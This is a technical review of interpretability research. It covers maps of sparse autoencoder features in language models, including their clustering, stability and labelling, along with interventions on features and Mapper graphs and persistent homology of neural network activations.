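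### Goodfire's map of Llama and Google's map of Gemma

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) presents an interactive UMAP layout of SAE features from an intermediate layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with publicly available weights, but does not state which vectors UMAP arranged. Goodfire trained the SAE only on internet chats, but the features cover a wide range of subjects, with clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, programming, physics, and the sounds and letters of words. Another cluster combines placeholders for names, citations and the prefixes of names.

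Goodfire noticed that many features for formatting tokens, and for text that recurs in every chat, such as the statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date, are isolated or in small groups far from the rest. Goodfire proposes two explanations. Formatting tokens often have very long activation vectors, so their features may also be long and therefore far from the others. Or the SAE and the model may have memorized text they saw so often, which could change how they represent it.

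The first explanation, based on length, works only if UMAP used straight-line distance on decoder directions of different lengths, and the article leaves out these details. If the explanation is right, repeating the layout with cosine similarity should bring the isolated groups back to the rest. Under the second explanation, rare formatting tokens should be less isolated than those in every chat. UMAP may also have exaggerated how remote the groups are.

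Goodfire deliberately left about 3.5% of the features out of the map, either because it considered them harmful or because they were never active. By February 2026 the company had deprecated the demo interface and the API through which people could use the features.

The map by Hussein and colleagues, from Google's PAIR group, shows 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It does not specify which layer the features come from or what determines their positions. The colours come from hierarchical clustering, which merges similar groups step by step, and a language model named the clusters.

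Hussein and colleagues observe that many of the features concern programming, and suggest that this reflects the training data. The link between frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet makes that plausible. But they give no count, and the area of a region on a UMAP layout is a poor substitute for one. Even a count would be hard to interpret because of feature splitting. Code has many distinct and very regular patterns, such as closing brackets and indentation, and an SAE might give each its own feature, so code could have a larger share of the features than of the training text. Comparing the two shares for several subjects would test this.

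### Maps from 2026 and features that span layers

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, place features close together if they are active in the same sentences. They used Gemma Scope features and a biology textbook. First they removed features that were not specific to biology, partly by comparing activations with those on history and geology textbooks. They then measured how often each remaining pair appeared together:

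J = (sentences with both features) / (sentences with at least one of them)

If one feature is active in 40 sentences, another in 30, and both in 20, then at least one is active in 50, and their Jaccard similarity is J = 20 / 50 = 0.4. A map based on this measure can place features for mitochondria and energy, for example, close together even if their decoder directions are not very similar.

Winnicki and colleagues marked on the map which features were active in each chapter, and most chapters occupied a compact area. The layout did not use the chapter divisions, but the filtering favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, so some of the agreement with the table of contents comes from the choice of features. Repeating the filtering without chapter information would show how large this effect is.

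They also connected features in layer 20 to features in layer 21 with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts one layer's activations from another's. For a chosen sentence, their graph shows which layer 20 features seem to contribute to which layer 21 features. An ordinary SAE cannot show this because it describes only a single layer.

A map that combines several layers may show the same feature many times. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues (2024) linked features to the most similar ones in the next layer. Many persisted from one layer to the next, while others became more specialized or behaved almost like logical combinations of earlier features. On a joint map, a feature that persists through 20 layers could appear as 20 neighbouring dots, and the 15 nearest neighbours of each dot might all be copies of the same feature.

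A crosscoder avoids the copies by learning one dictionary for several layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer, so a mapmaker has to decide which vector to plot. One option is to join a feature's vectors end to end, but then two features that write exactly the same vector, one only to layer 5 and the other only to layer 20, would have a cosine similarity of zero.

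Crosscoder features may also span fewer layers than their decoder vectors suggest. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the lengths of these vectors are spread evenly over the layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. A map that used the lengths to show where features belong would therefore assign most of them to all layers. The paper's alternative hides random layers during training so that features cannot rely on just one, which roughly doubles the measure of how well the layers work together.

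*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) extends the shared dictionary from layers of one model to multiple models. In this paper, "atlas" means the dictionary itself, not a two-dimensional layout of it. Researchers interpret the features once and fit only a new linear decoder for each additional model. A layout of such a dictionary would give each shared feature the same position for all the models, whereas positions in separate atlases do not correspond.

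*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups SAE features by the tasks that activate them. It records how features respond to a large collection of test datasets and clusters those with similar responses into "parcels", a term from brain mapping. Gemma2-2B has 270 parcels, and a parcel can include features from many layers. One parcel that detects contradictions between two statements includes features from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

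Sun and colleagues chose 270 parcels by scoring different numbers between 10 and 300, partly on the quality of the descriptions, so 270 is not a natural count of the model's functions. The passages that most activate the same parcel are more similar (0.64) than those that most activate different parcels (0.43), but this is partly expected because the features were grouped by the texts they respond to. Interventions give stronger evidence, since suppressing the parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

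## Whether nearby features are related in the model

Templeton and colleagues concluded from three hand-picked neighbourhoods that nearby features have related meanings. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on a whole dictionary of features. They grouped the features by when they are active, without using their directions, and then checked whether the groups occupy different parts of the space.

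### Grouping features without their positions

Li and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. They ran up to four 256-token blocks from each of 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features had an activation above 1 in each block. Two features can share a block without responding to the same token, so counts of shared blocks mostly reflect what a passage is about.

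For each pair of features, the phi coefficient measures how far their activity goes together:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a) b(N − b))

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only the first or only the second. The first feature is active in a of the N blocks and the second in b. If one feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, another in 50, and both together in 40, φ is about 0.54. Phi is zero for unrelated features, however common they are. Two unrelated features that are each active in 800 of 1,000 blocks would both be active in about 640, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 but a φ of 0.

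Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which divides a network of pairwise similarities into a chosen number of groups. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The researchers call these groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. They tried five measures of co-occurrence, and all five separated out code and mathematics. The φ measure gave the best match with the features' positions.

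They measured the match in two ways. First, they clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much a feature's group in one clustering reveals about its group in the other. E is the value of I expected by chance, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings, which is the value of I when the groupings are identical. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Second, they trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on the 20% of features they held back.

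### What 954 standard deviations measure

To estimate chance levels, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters many features at a time and recomputed the AMI. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. For the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random ones, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than the accuracy with random directions. These results show that position and activity are related in this dictionary, and distortion in a layout can't explain them because both tests use the original directions.

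These numbers measure how certain the relation is, not how strong it is. With many features, even a weak relation can be beyond doubt. Suppose each method splits 16,000 features into two equal halves, and the halves agree for 60% of the features, where chance would give 50%. The AMI would be only about 0.03, but it would be roughly 450 standard deviations above chance.

Rejecting a random arrangement also doesn't show that the lobes are separate. Spectral clustering returns two groups whenever the user asks for two. If features ranged smoothly from pure code through technical prose to fiction, clustering would still split them into two groups in different parts of the space, and both tests would give a highly significant result. Evidence for discrete lobes would need to show fewer features between them than in a smooth cloud of the same overall shape. Li and colleagues display the lobes with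 t-SNE, which can't provide that evidence because it can create gaps that aren't in the data.

### Parallelograms and the shape of the whole dictionary

Li and colleagues also looked for finer structure. In a well-known example from word vectors, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are roughly the same, so the four words form a parallelogram. If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid. The researchers computed the differences between pairs of decoder directions and clustered these differences with k-means, expecting each cluster to represent one relation, such as country to capital.

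They found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer, using pairs of words with known relations. There, the direction of greatest variation mainly encoded word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the trapezoid that these four words should form. The researchers made the shapes much clearer by removing such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation between relations relative to the variation within them.

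Some of that improvement follows from the method, which uses the labelled relations to choose directions that separate them. Testing it on word pairs left out of the fitting would be fairer. The clearer shapes are in the activations, so they don't show that the SAE features form parallelograms.

At the largest scale, the cloud of decoder vectors is wider in some directions than others. In layer 12, the variance along the k-th widest direction falls roughly as k^−0.47, so the hundredth direction has about 11% of the variance of the first. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents are about −0.24 and −0.25, and the hundredth direction has about a third of the variance of the first. High cosine similarities between unrelated features are more common in an uneven cloud than in a round one. A mapmaker should therefore compare a pair's similarity with that of random pairs from the same dictionary, not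 with zero.

### How correlated words produce clusters

Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that some of it can come from which words appear together. They reduced passages of Wikipedia to lists of which of 10,000 common words each contained, with no word order or grammar. Then they trained a small network to compress each list into fewer numbers and recover it. The network estimates whether word i is present as

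f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is in the passage and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its direction. In the standard account of superposition, the sum over other words is interference that the network has to filter out. But if words tend to appear together, the interference can help. In an invented example, "Christmas" might contribute 0.4 to its own estimate, while "December" and "winter" contribute 0.3 each. Together they give the correct value of 1. If "December" and "winter" appear without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative offset bᵢ can suppress the false signal.

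Words that appear alongside similar words therefore get similar directions. When Prieto and colleagues compressed the lists to 200 numbers, a UMAP layout of the directions showed clusters of sports, proper names and verbs. With 800 numbers the clusters were weaker, because the network had more room to store words separately. The clusters returned when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also used in training language models. Weight decay favors shared directions because storing 10,000 words separately takes a total squared length of about 10,000, while projecting them all onto 200 shared directions takes only 200.

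The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in language models. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and PCA on the raw word lists gives the same circle. So clusters and circles on a map of a language model may show only that the model has learned word statistics, which doesn't mean it uses the circle to compute anything.

Other arrangements cannot come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once, so no city kept company with any other. The network nevertheless learned the cities' coordinates. A linear probe, which reads a quantity off the activations as a weighted sum, recovered the positions of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98. They found something similar in a network that adds numbers on a clock face, where the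 numbers lie on circles. They then removed parts of each network's representation and measured its accuracy:

| Parts kept | City directions | Clock addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the coordinates or circles | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those | 22.4% | 3.1% |

These networks need the geometry to do their tasks. A map of either network could look much like the circle of months, so only the removal distinguishes the two cases from the months.

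### One quantity cut into many features

A circle of months also raises a problem for any map of SAE features, because each feature is a single direction and can't represent the whole circle. The circle is an example of a feature manifold, a set of activations that varies continuously with some quantity, such as an angle, a date or a temperature. An SAE can cover a manifold with several features, each active over one part of it, and the map will then show several dots for a single manifold.

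Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a plain circle. They found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features rose to several dozen, with each feature covering a shorter arc. If the features are evenly spaced, neighbours have these cosine similarities:

| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Cosine similarity |
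|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 |

With 24 features, the circle would probably appear as a tight cluster on a map. When there are only four, neighbouring features look unrelated by cosine similarity, even though the four together represent a single quantity.

Such tiling could also use up the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many features nᵢ to spend on each concept i, so as to minimize

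Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often the concept occurs and Lᵢ the remaining loss when it occurs. For a concept that is simply present or absent, the first feature removes most of the loss and further ones achieve nothing. For a manifold, each extra feature may help a little, and if the manifold is common enough, that little can outweigh a rare concept's first feature. In one simulation with a single slowly improving manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

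No one knows whether this happens in real dictionaries. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAE did not tile the manifold and the loss soon stopped falling. Real activations may be more like these points, since a concept can be present more or less strongly.

Tiling of some kind does occur in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where days of the week lie on a circle, years on a helix and temperatures along a line. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE could represent such a shape:

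- In capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths give the position.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch and hardly overlaps with the others.
- In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough.

Five types of SAE were trained, and they mostly showed dilution. They needed many more features to reconstruct a manifold than it has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A reader who saw a last-digit feature on a map might label it "years ending in 7" and not realize that it is one part of a timeline.

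Bhalla and colleagues then tested which measure of similarity puts the pieces back together. They took the three most relevant features for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures) and checked whether features of the same manifold came out as more similar than features of different ones. Decoder cosine similarity failed. Two measures based on activity did best. One was the probability that a feature is active given that another is. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

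p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Each sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, hᵢ accounts for how common the feature is, and Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between features i and j after accounting for the other features. A feature for Monday and one for Thursday would have a strongly negative J because they are almost never active on the same token, and this exclusion is a sign that they belong together.

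The test covers only nine features, but it limits how far the result of Li and colleagues extends. They counted features as occurring together if both were active within 256 tokens, and a passage that mentions Monday may well mention Thursday. At that scale, cosine similarity can be used to distinguish code from conversation, but it may not show which features divide up the same quantity.

### Whether a second dictionary has the same neighbours

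A map shows one dictionary, and training the SAE again from a different random start gives a different one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between such pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Only 30% of features were shared in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a 32,000-feature dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when they compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had accurate labels, so they aren't all meaningless by-products of training.

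Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These rates are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model is different and the test is easier, requiring only the decoder directions to match.

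Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. They removed more of the unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Labels for unstable features tended to describe spelling or punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of labels for stable features.

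Unstable features from different runs span much the same subspace, even though they rarely reappear individually. For example, three features can cover a circle at 120-degree intervals, and a second run might place its three features halfway between them. The nearest features in the two runs would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, below the threshold for a match, although both sets cover the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that individual features in Llama differed between types of SAE, but that each type's features together placed points on a manifold in closely matching positions.

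This suggests that a region of the map may be more trustworthy than any single dot in it. Both teams also found that SAEs that enforce sparsity by penalizing total activation were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the more stable type reconstructed the activations less accurately. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

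### Labels from the strongest activations, and labels for random networks

Most readers judge whether neighbouring features are related by reading their labels. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and a language model writes its label from the 16 strongest activations, the label is based on 0.16% of those tokens. On the rest, the feature may be responding to something broader or different. Two features can therefore look related because their strongest activations are similar, while features that usually respond to the same text can look unrelated.

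*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checks for this bias by scoring the labels again using only randomly chosen fragments of text. The paper concludes that the high scores were not an artefact of the strongest activations. It adds that random fragments probably understate the quality of SAE features, because each feature is active on few of them. This supports the labels on average, but a mapmaker who relies on a particular label still needs to look at examples that activate the feature more weakly.

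A label can also be accurate without describing anything the model learned, as Bricken and colleagues saw in a one-layer model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and randomized models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in several ways, trained SAEs on the models' activations and had a language model write and test the labels. Labels for the randomized models often scored close to those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

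The control suggests that even random layers pass on a recognizable trace of a word as long as the word always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random ones.

Maps of written explanations are especially likely to show groupings that the network did not learn. If a random network has one feature for "goalkeeper" and another for "penalty", a text-embedding model will place their labels close together, and the map will have a football region even though the network learned nothing about football. A map of decoder directions is safer, provided the word vectors are random too. In one of Heap and colleagues' versions of the random network, the word vectors came from the trained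 model, where related words may already be close together.

The stability of features across runs distinguishes trained models from random ones better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared from run to run, although many still had high label scores. Li and colleagues did not include a random-weight control. Repeating their comparison of lobes and directions on a randomized Gemma would show how much of the match depends on training.

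Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or more. Label accuracy was 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

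In the second version, the directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a learned component of length 0.6. Two features that began perpendicular but learned the same component would have a cosine similarity of 0.36, which is high enough to make them neighbours in a large dictionary. The version with fixed directions is more informative about maps. If the starting directions are independent, any closeness between them is due to chance, yet many of the features would still have sensible labels.

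### What interventions on features add

Researchers can also change features and see how the output changes. The case for doing this is strongest when a feature's position is a poor guide to when it is active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built small networks with known concepts and looked for SAE features whose decoder directions matched them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present. The same was true of 17 of 22 in a poorly trained SAE, including some with almost perfect matches.

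One cause is that a network can store two rarely used concepts as opposite directions along one line. If the researcher ignores the sign, a single decoder direction matches both concepts, but ReLU lets the feature respond to only one. Adding the direction to the activations can still steer the network towards one concept, and subtracting it can steer towards the other. So a direction's position can correctly indicate how it affects the output but give a wrong indication of when the feature is active.

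*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes the general point that a high cosine similarity means only that two features write similar vectors, not that one influences the other. This is compatible with using decoder directions to compare what features mean. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) prefers them to encoder weights for this purpose because the encoder weights act as gates that have to stay closed on most inputs.

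Even writing similar vectors doesn't guarantee similar effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature at a time from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the logits changed:

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with it

They used the SAE's reconstruction in both cases so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of the feature. If a feature had one fixed effect, Δ would point the same way in every context, but this was rare. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had fairly orderly effects, usually spread over several directions. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as expected when the word to copy keeps changing. The decoder direction determines the immediate change to the activations, but later layers turn that change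 into different outputs depending on the context.

This complicates Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that a map of decoder directions groups features by their effects. A direct test would remove two neighbouring features one at a time, in the same contexts, and compare the two values of Δ. The neighbours are related in the model's computation if their effects are more alike than the effects of distant pairs that are active as often and as strongly.

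Bhalla and colleagues' experiments with whole manifolds come closer to such evidence. They moved Llama's activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Nearby points on the circle of days therefore produce similar behaviour. Because they moved the activations directly, the result supports the circle but not any particular set of features used to describe it.

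Interventions need controls, just as labels do. Korznikov and colleagues used features to edit facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines scored 0.73. Completely fixed random directions scored lower, at around 0.6, so learned directions help. But a search among tens of thousands of features can find a combination that produces the desired edit even if their directions are random. Choosing neighbours from the map before testing them avoids that search.

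## Mapper graphs and other topological summaries of activations

A Mapper graph groups activation vectors that lie close together in the original representation space, without first placing them on a plane. Each node is a group, and an edge joins two groups that share vectors. *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Memoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced the method for data of any kind. It belongs to topological data analysis, which studies features of shape such as separate pieces, branches and loops. Most of the field's work on neural networks concerns their internal representations, according to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023).

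### How Mapper builds a graph

The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a lens, which is a function that gives each vector a single number, such as its length.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
3. For each interval, take the vectors whose numbers fall inside it and cluster them in the original space, with any clustering algorithm.
4. Draw a node for each cluster and an edge between any two clusters that share a vector.

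The overlap is what makes edges possible, because a vector that falls into two intervals can belong to two clusters.

Rathore and colleagues illustrate the steps with points scattered around a circle. The lens is each point's distance from the lowest point, and there are three intervals that overlap by 30%. If the circle has a radius of 1, the distances run from 0 to 2, and the intervals are roughly 0 to 0.83, 0.58 to 1.42 and 1.17 to 2. The points in the first interval form an arc around the bottom of the circle, and those in the third form an arc around the top. The points in the middle interval form two arcs, one on each side, so they produce two clusters. Each side arc shares points with the bottom and top arcs, so the four nodes form a loop.

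Other settings give other graphs of the same circle. With DBSCAN, the most important setting is the radius within which two points count as neighbours:

| Change to the settings | Graph |
|---|---|
| None, with a small DBSCAN radius | Loop of four nodes |
| Two intervals instead of three | Two nodes joined by an edge |
| No overlap | Four nodes with no edges |
| DBSCAN radius of 1.2, which merges the two side arcs | Chain of three nodes |
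| Distance from the centre as the lens | Chain of three nodes |

In the last case, all the points are nearly the same distance from the centre, so each interval contains points from all the way around and the loop disappears. For neural networks, researchers usually use the length of the activation vector as the lens. If the vectors for the days of the week formed a circle around the origin, this lens could not show it.

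### Branches and loops in InceptionV1

Rathore and colleagues built TopoAct, a tool that displays Mapper graphs of activations from image classifiers. For InceptionV1, they used 300 images from each of the 1,000 classes and took one activation vector per image from a random position, giving 300,000 vectors. They used 70 intervals with overlaps of 20%, 30% or 50%. They either fixed the DBSCAN radius at 1,000 or chose it separately for each layer from the typical distance between a vector and its fifth nearest neighbour, which gave radii from 260 in mixed5b to 1,750 in mixed4a. With three overlaps, two ways of setting the radius and nine layers, they produced 54 graphs.

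One graph of mixed4c has a node with 381 vectors whose most common classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Two branches start there, and each node along them has a picture made from its average vector. The pictures look like animal legs along one branch, where the main classes are breeds of dog and horse, and like distorted human faces along the other. The second branch's class names have little to do with faces, but the photographs its vectors come from show people, mostly in close-up. It makes sense that the branches meet where they do, because photographs of rugby players and elephants show both legs and faces.

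In mixed5a, the node that mixes birds and dogs is also a branching point, with one branch leading to birds' faces in profile and the other to the eyes and snouts of mammals. In mixed4d, six clusters, mostly of dogs and foxes, form a loop whose pictures go from fur to ears to eyes and noses. Rathore and colleagues suggest that branches separate different kinds of feature and that some loops connect different parts of the same kind of object.

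They checked the leg and face branches in three ways. On t-SNE and UMAP layouts of the same layer, the vectors from these branches were scattered over the whole map. When they applied PCA to the branch vectors alone, the two groups lay along different directions. When they applied PCA to about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region, the branch vectors still stood out.

The second check is weaker than it looks because DBSCAN had already put the legs and the faces in different clusters, so a plot of only those vectors was likely to separate them. The third is better because it includes vectors that the graph did not select. It supports two distinct groups, but it doesn't show that they split from a common stem, as a branch implies.

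The branches and loops in the published examples also consist of fairly small clusters. Rathore and colleagues explain that several clusters in the graphs contain thousands of vectors and are hard to interpret, and that the pictures are more meaningful for small clusters. The examples therefore leave out much of what the layer does with ordinary patches.

### Separation of classes in ResNet-18

Rathore and colleagues also studied ResNet-18, trained to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. In the last layer they examined, one node contains both deer and horses, with one branch for deer and another for horses. No earlier layer showed such a clear split. They propose, without having tested it, that engineers could use such splits to decide where to intervene. If a network still confuses two classes after they branch apart, engineers might add neurons to the later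 layers or collect more training images of those classes.

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) followed the separation of classes through the layers. They ran the experiment on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, once with one random activation vector per image and once with the vectors from every position. In both cases, the last layer's graph has a centre of nodes with mixed classes and short vectors, and the branches extending from it each have a single class and longer vectors. The pattern fades in earlier layers. With vectors chosen from the part of the image that shows the object, clear branches already appear one layer earlier.

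Background vectors also separate the classes in those two layers, and Purvine and colleagues infer that the background probably helps the network tell classes apart. However, a vector this late in the network depends on much of a small image, so a "background" vector may still contain information about the animal.

They measure the separation with a purity score. If a node contains vectors from c classes, its purity is

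α = 1 / c

The purity of a vector is the average purity of the nodes that contain it, and the purity of a class is the average purity of its vectors. For example, a deer vector that belongs to one node with only deer and another with deer and horses has a purity of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Purity was generally higher in deeper layers, which fits the idea that the network gradually separates the classes.

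The purity score doesn't account for how many vectors each class has in a node, so a node with 99 deer vectors and one horse vector has the same purity as a node with 50 of each. It also tends to be higher for small nodes, since a node with five vectors can't contain ten classes. Purvine and colleagues chose a different DBSCAN radius for each layer, which affects the size of the nodes. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing the purity would show how much of the increase comes from node size.

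### Why short vectors mix and long ones separate

The pattern of a mixed centre and pure branches could come partly from the choice of lens. Two vectors of length r with an angle θ between them are

2r sin(θ/2)

apart. Suppose that deer and horse vectors always point in directions 60 degrees apart. If their length is 1, the distance between them is also 1, and if their length is 5, it is 5. With a DBSCAN radius of 2, short deer and horse vectors end up in the same cluster and long ones in different clusters. The graph then branches, even though the angle between the two classes never changes.

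Such a branch reflects the arrangement of the vectors, because weak activations are closer together in the original space. But the branch doesn't show that the network distinguishes deer from horses only when it responds strongly. Researchers could test this by scaling all vectors to length 1 before clustering and still using the original lengths as the lens. If the branches remain, the vectors' directions must move apart as the vectors get longer.

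### Persistent homology

Purvine and colleagues also used persistent homology, which needs no lens or fixed radius. As a distance ε increases from zero, the method connects every pair of points at most ε apart and fills in each triangle whose three sides are present. Separate pieces merge, and loops appear and then fill in. The method records the values of ε at which each piece or loop appears and vanishes. A plot of these pairs is called a persistence diagram.

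Twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 form a loop at ε = 0.52, when each point connects to its two nearest neighbours. At ε = 1.73, the first triangles that enclose the centre appear and fill in the loop. The loop lasts over a long range of ε, whereas loops caused by noise usually vanish soon after they appear.

For each layer of ResNet-18, Purvine and colleagues took the longest activation vector from each of 1,000 test images and computed a persistence diagram. They measured the distance between the diagrams of every pair of layers. To see whether the results were reproducible, they trained 100 networks from different random starts and compared a layer's distances to the other layers of its own network with its distances to the same layers of another network. The two sets of distances had an average correlation of about 0.91, so the topology of the activations changes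 from layer to layer in much the same way each time the network is trained.

The measure failed a second test, in which Purvine and colleagues removed principal components from a layer's vectors. A good measure should change noticeably once enough information is gone, but this one's sensitivity to the loss depended heavily on the layer. Persistence diagrams also depend on scale, because doubling the length of every vector doubles every value of ε. Without rescaling, a distance between two layers may partly reflect the size of their activations instead of their shape.

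A persistence diagram can show that a layer has a long-lasting loop, but it contains no images or labels, so it cannot show which photographs lie along the loop. A Mapper graph can show those photographs.

### Word meanings in BERT

Mapper needs only a set of vectors, so it works on language models too. Rathore and colleagues applied it to BERT's vectors for about 82,000 tokens of text. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, produces a 768-number vector for each token at each of its 12 layers. In the last layer's graph, "me" and "my" share a chain of nodes before "me" splits off into its own branch. One of the "my" nodes includes the phrase "riding on me bike", where a dialect speaker uses "me" to mean "my". This suggests that a token's position in the graph depends on its grammatical role as well as its spelling, although the evidence is a single sentence. In another graph, the word "in"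 has separate branches for times and places.

A specialist in language processing worked with them to interpret these graphs, which meant reading many sentences for each node. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Mapper*, hand most of this work to a language model, GPT-4o in their first experiments. It writes an explanation of a node, an edge, a path between two nodes or a whole connected part of the graph, called a component. The tool then tests each explanation as follows:

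1. The language model rewrites each sentence by changing one word, while keeping the word under study.
2. BERT processes the new sentences. The tool keeps those in which the vector for the word under study stays close to the original node.
3. The language model writes a second explanation from the new sentences alone.
4. A text-embedding model measures the cosine similarity between the two explanations, which gives a consistency score.

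Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify prepositions by meaning and followed the word "since", which can refer to a time or a reason. In layer 1 the two meanings are mixed. In layer 6 they lie along a path from one to the other, and by layer 12 "since" is divided among three separate components. The explanation of the path in layer 6 had a consistency score of 0.8. The separation in layer 12 is less surprising than the path, because fine-tuning trained the network to distinguish these meanings.

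A high consistency score is limited evidence that an explanation is correct. Step 2 removes sentences that moved away from the node, so the second explanation describes examples chosen for their similarity to the first set. The same language model writes both explanations, so it can make the same mistake twice. Yan and colleagues state that the score measures stability, not correctness.

In Yan and colleagues' study with six experts, one expert compared two components containing the word "resource". The language model described one as being about "abundance or lack" and the other as being about scarcity, with a consistency score of 0.92. The expert objected that lack and scarcity are nearly the same thing and considered the score misleading. Across the 26 recorded cases, the experts accepted the language model's interpretation 19 times and rejected it three times. In about half of the cases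 they had no interpretation of their own beforehand, so they may sometimes have agreed only because the explanation sounded plausible.

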